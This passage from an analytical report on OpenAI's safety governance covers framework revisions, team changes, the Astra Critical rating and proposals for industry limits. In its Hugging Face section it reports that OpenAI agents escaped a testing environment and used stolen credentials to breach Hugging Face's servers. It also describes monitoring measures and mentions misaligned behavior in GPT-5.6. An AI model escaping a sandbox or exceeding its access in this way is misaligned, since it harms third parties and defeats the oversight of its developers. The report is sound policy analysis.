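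The revision also changed what OpenAI measured. The first version covered cybersecurity, persuasion, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The main categories in the second are biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. According to one of Fortune's sources, GPT-4o may have exceeded OpenAI's limit for persuasion in 2024. OpenAI's separate *Frontier Governance Framework* lists harmful manipulation among its risks, but the framework OpenAI uses to decide whether a model may launch no longer gives persuasion the same weight.

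Steven Adler welcomed the update overall but accused OpenAI of "quietly reducing its safety commitments". The company had dropped an earlier promise to test versions of its models that it had trained further to be good at risky subjects such as bioengineering. Such tests matter because someone who steals a model, or finds a way to train it further, may get abilities out of it that the standard version never displayed.

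Adler's old team had helped invent tests for dangerous capabilities, and in 2025 OpenAI had better rules for using them than when the team began. But *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside analysis, found that the company had not yet specified what it would do when a model reached a Critical threshold. Adler had made nearly the same complaint about the tests in his Cognitive Revolution interview that spring.

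In the same month, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, explaining that it was not a frontier model. It had also released Deep Research, a web research tool, weeks before publishing the tool's safety report, in which it did call the product a frontier model. The Financial Times reported that the company had cut the time for safety tests from months to days. A spokesperson told Obsolete that OpenAI's practices were still "really rigorous" and that such descriptions were not very fair. But the company kept publishing unflattering results. When it launched GPT-5.6 in July 2026, Zeff reported, it disclosed that the model showed concerning kinds of misaligned behavior compared with earlier models.

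### Hugging Face and Astra

In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped from a testing environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. The agents were seeking information they needed for a task, according to Chan (2026), *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. Chief scientist Jakub Pachocki said OpenAI's monitoring system did not cover the unreleased model responsible because the company had underestimated what the model could do (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*).

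Brundage had told his colleagues in October 2024 that internal deployment would become more important. The breach happened during testing rather than ordinary internal use, but it was the same kind of problem, because a powerful model did harm before any launch could prompt a review. The framework is weak here because it requires safeguards during development only for models that reach Critical, and OpenAI learns whether a model is Critical by testing it. The requirement therefore applies only after testing, which can be the most dangerous stage.

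Outside experts disagreed about whether the model had reached the Critical threshold. One told Fortune (2026) that the threshold might require a more severe attack, such as taking control of a computer's operating system at the deepest level. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, said that if this case did not count, OpenAI needed to explain how the threshold worked. If experts cannot apply the threshold to such a dramatic case, it is not yet precise enough to hold a company to.

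The next test went better for OpenAI. In early August it announced that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra, a model it was preparing, and slowed the work. It held back its largest training run and paused about two weeks of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for successful attempts. It also made new monitoring compulsory for its most capable models. The system samples every token, or fragment of text, that a model produces, and should raise an alarm within 30 minutes of worrying activity. The monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power a run needs, so a 50-day run takes 60 days on the same machines.

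OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, confirmed that the model met the Critical threshold, the first to do so. With the right tools, it could find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI said the rating required stronger safeguards.

This is the best evidence for OpenAI's side. The company had already divided up the Preparedness team when it made the decision, but it still followed its own rule despite a real downside. However, the rule came from a period when OpenAI had a dedicated team, and the pause followed a public embarrassment that made caution much easier to defend. OpenAI also decided that it had to rewrite the framework, most of which dates from 2023, because it no longer fitted the systems the company was building. On 28 September, OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*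 that developers should have to document the safety of any advanced reinforcement learning run before continuing it, and that it was still working on a framework to make this a rule.

Eleven days later OpenAI confirmed that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Balesni believed it was for putting safety above the company's near-term interests. Korbak said the company objected to how he had communicated with METR, which it had brought in to investigate the breach, although talking to METR was his job. OpenAI replied that the three had broken clear policies on sensitive information and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It gave no details, so outsiders cannot judge who was right. The researchers also feared that the company's messages about the case had made colleagues less willing to disagree openly. Staff across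 the company can do the work of a separate safety team only if they feel safe objecting to managers who want to ship a model, and even a justified firing could make that harder.

### The November 2026 proposal

In November 2026, Pachocki called for industry-wide limits, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*. A week later, Altman and Brockman published a fuller version, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed that laboratories agree on how far AI may exceed human ability, and that each show adequate safeguards before passing the next threshold. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved. Altman and Brockman wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future.

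*OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) quotes Altman and Brockman's argument that an AI vastly beyond human understanding "may also be beyond our control", even if it were perfectly aligned. This is close to the old distinction between alignment and readiness, which was the reason for having an AGI Readiness team. Altman and Brockman also argued that competition helps prevent a concentration of power, a danger that Campbell testified had particularly worried the team.

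Pachocki suggested measuring capability by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. A tester hides the next word of a passage and records the probability the model gave to the correct word. Perplexity is one divided by the geometric mean of those probabilities. If a model gives the correct word a probability of 1/2 in one place and 1/8 in another, the geometric mean is 1/4 and the perplexity is 4, so the model was as unsure as if it were choosing among four equally likely words. A better model has a lower perplexity, so a limit on capability would be a minimum perplexity that no laboratory may go below without proving that its safeguards work.

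Any laboratory can easily calculate perplexity. But training a finished model to reason, use tools or work in teams can make it far more capable without making it any better at predicting text. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were dangerous because of what they could do with tools. OpenAI proposes to combine perplexity with other tests, and it wants the first safety check to assess how well people can monitor a model. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), the company had left open the exact threshold and how a laboratory would pass the check.

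OpenAI argued that a laboratory that holds back alone falls behind its rivals, which is the problem Adler described when he announced his departure. A shared limit is the right kind of answer, but it does little until other companies accept it and someone can verify that they comply. The proposal is therefore good evidence of what OpenAI's leaders now think the industry needs, but weaker evidence that OpenAI itself is ready, since a company can sincerely ask for a rule it could not yet meet.

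### Which of the team's jobs somebody still does

| What the AGI Readiness staff and their predecessors did | Who took it over |
|---|---|
| Economic research | Ronnie Chatterji's group |
| Tests for dangerous capabilities | Preparedness, now with separate leaders for each subject under Saachi Jain |
| Bringing in outsiders to probe models | Four outside organizations that work inside OpenAI |
| Projects handed to Mission Alignment | Seven staff, whom OpenAI moved to other teams; Achiam has left |
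| Advice to executives and the board on the company's own readiness | No known successor |
| Policy research that staff published under their own names | No known successor |

The work with outsiders has probably advanced furthest. On 16 November OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would assess its alignment work, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. The arrangements cover secure access, disputes and publication. The three fired researchers had urged OpenAI to keep its promise to admit such monitors, and five weeks later it did. The scheme resembles the outside audits that Brundage now promotes, although OpenAI chose the assessors and no law obliges it to keep them.

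Brundage's advice to the board is harder to replace with a committee. The Safety Advisory Group and the board's Safety and Security Committee consider whether a particular model needs more safeguards. Brundage's job was to assess whether the company could handle models that did not exist yet, and to tell the directors where the gaps were. Someone may do this privately, but OpenAI has not announced who. Schulman, Weng and Madry were on the board committee when it began in May 2024, and all three had left it by April 2025. This was partly because OpenAI had decided to make it an independent committee of directors, but it also left the committee with fewer people who had worked on safety inside the company.

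The need for such advice has become more urgent. *OpenAI's Reset* in eWeek reported that Altman told TIME he expected OpenAI to have, by the end of 2026, an internal system it would call AGI.

OpenAI's policy research has moved from its researchers to its executives. In 2023 and 2024, researchers such as Brundage, Adler and Campbell wrote papers on regulation, agents and online identity. The November 2026 proposal, which covers much of the same ground, was published under the names of Altman, Brockman and OpenAI. Executives can commit the company to a policy, which researchers could not do, but they are less likely to publish findings that make the policy look inadequate. Brundage left partly because he wanted the freedom to publish such findings.
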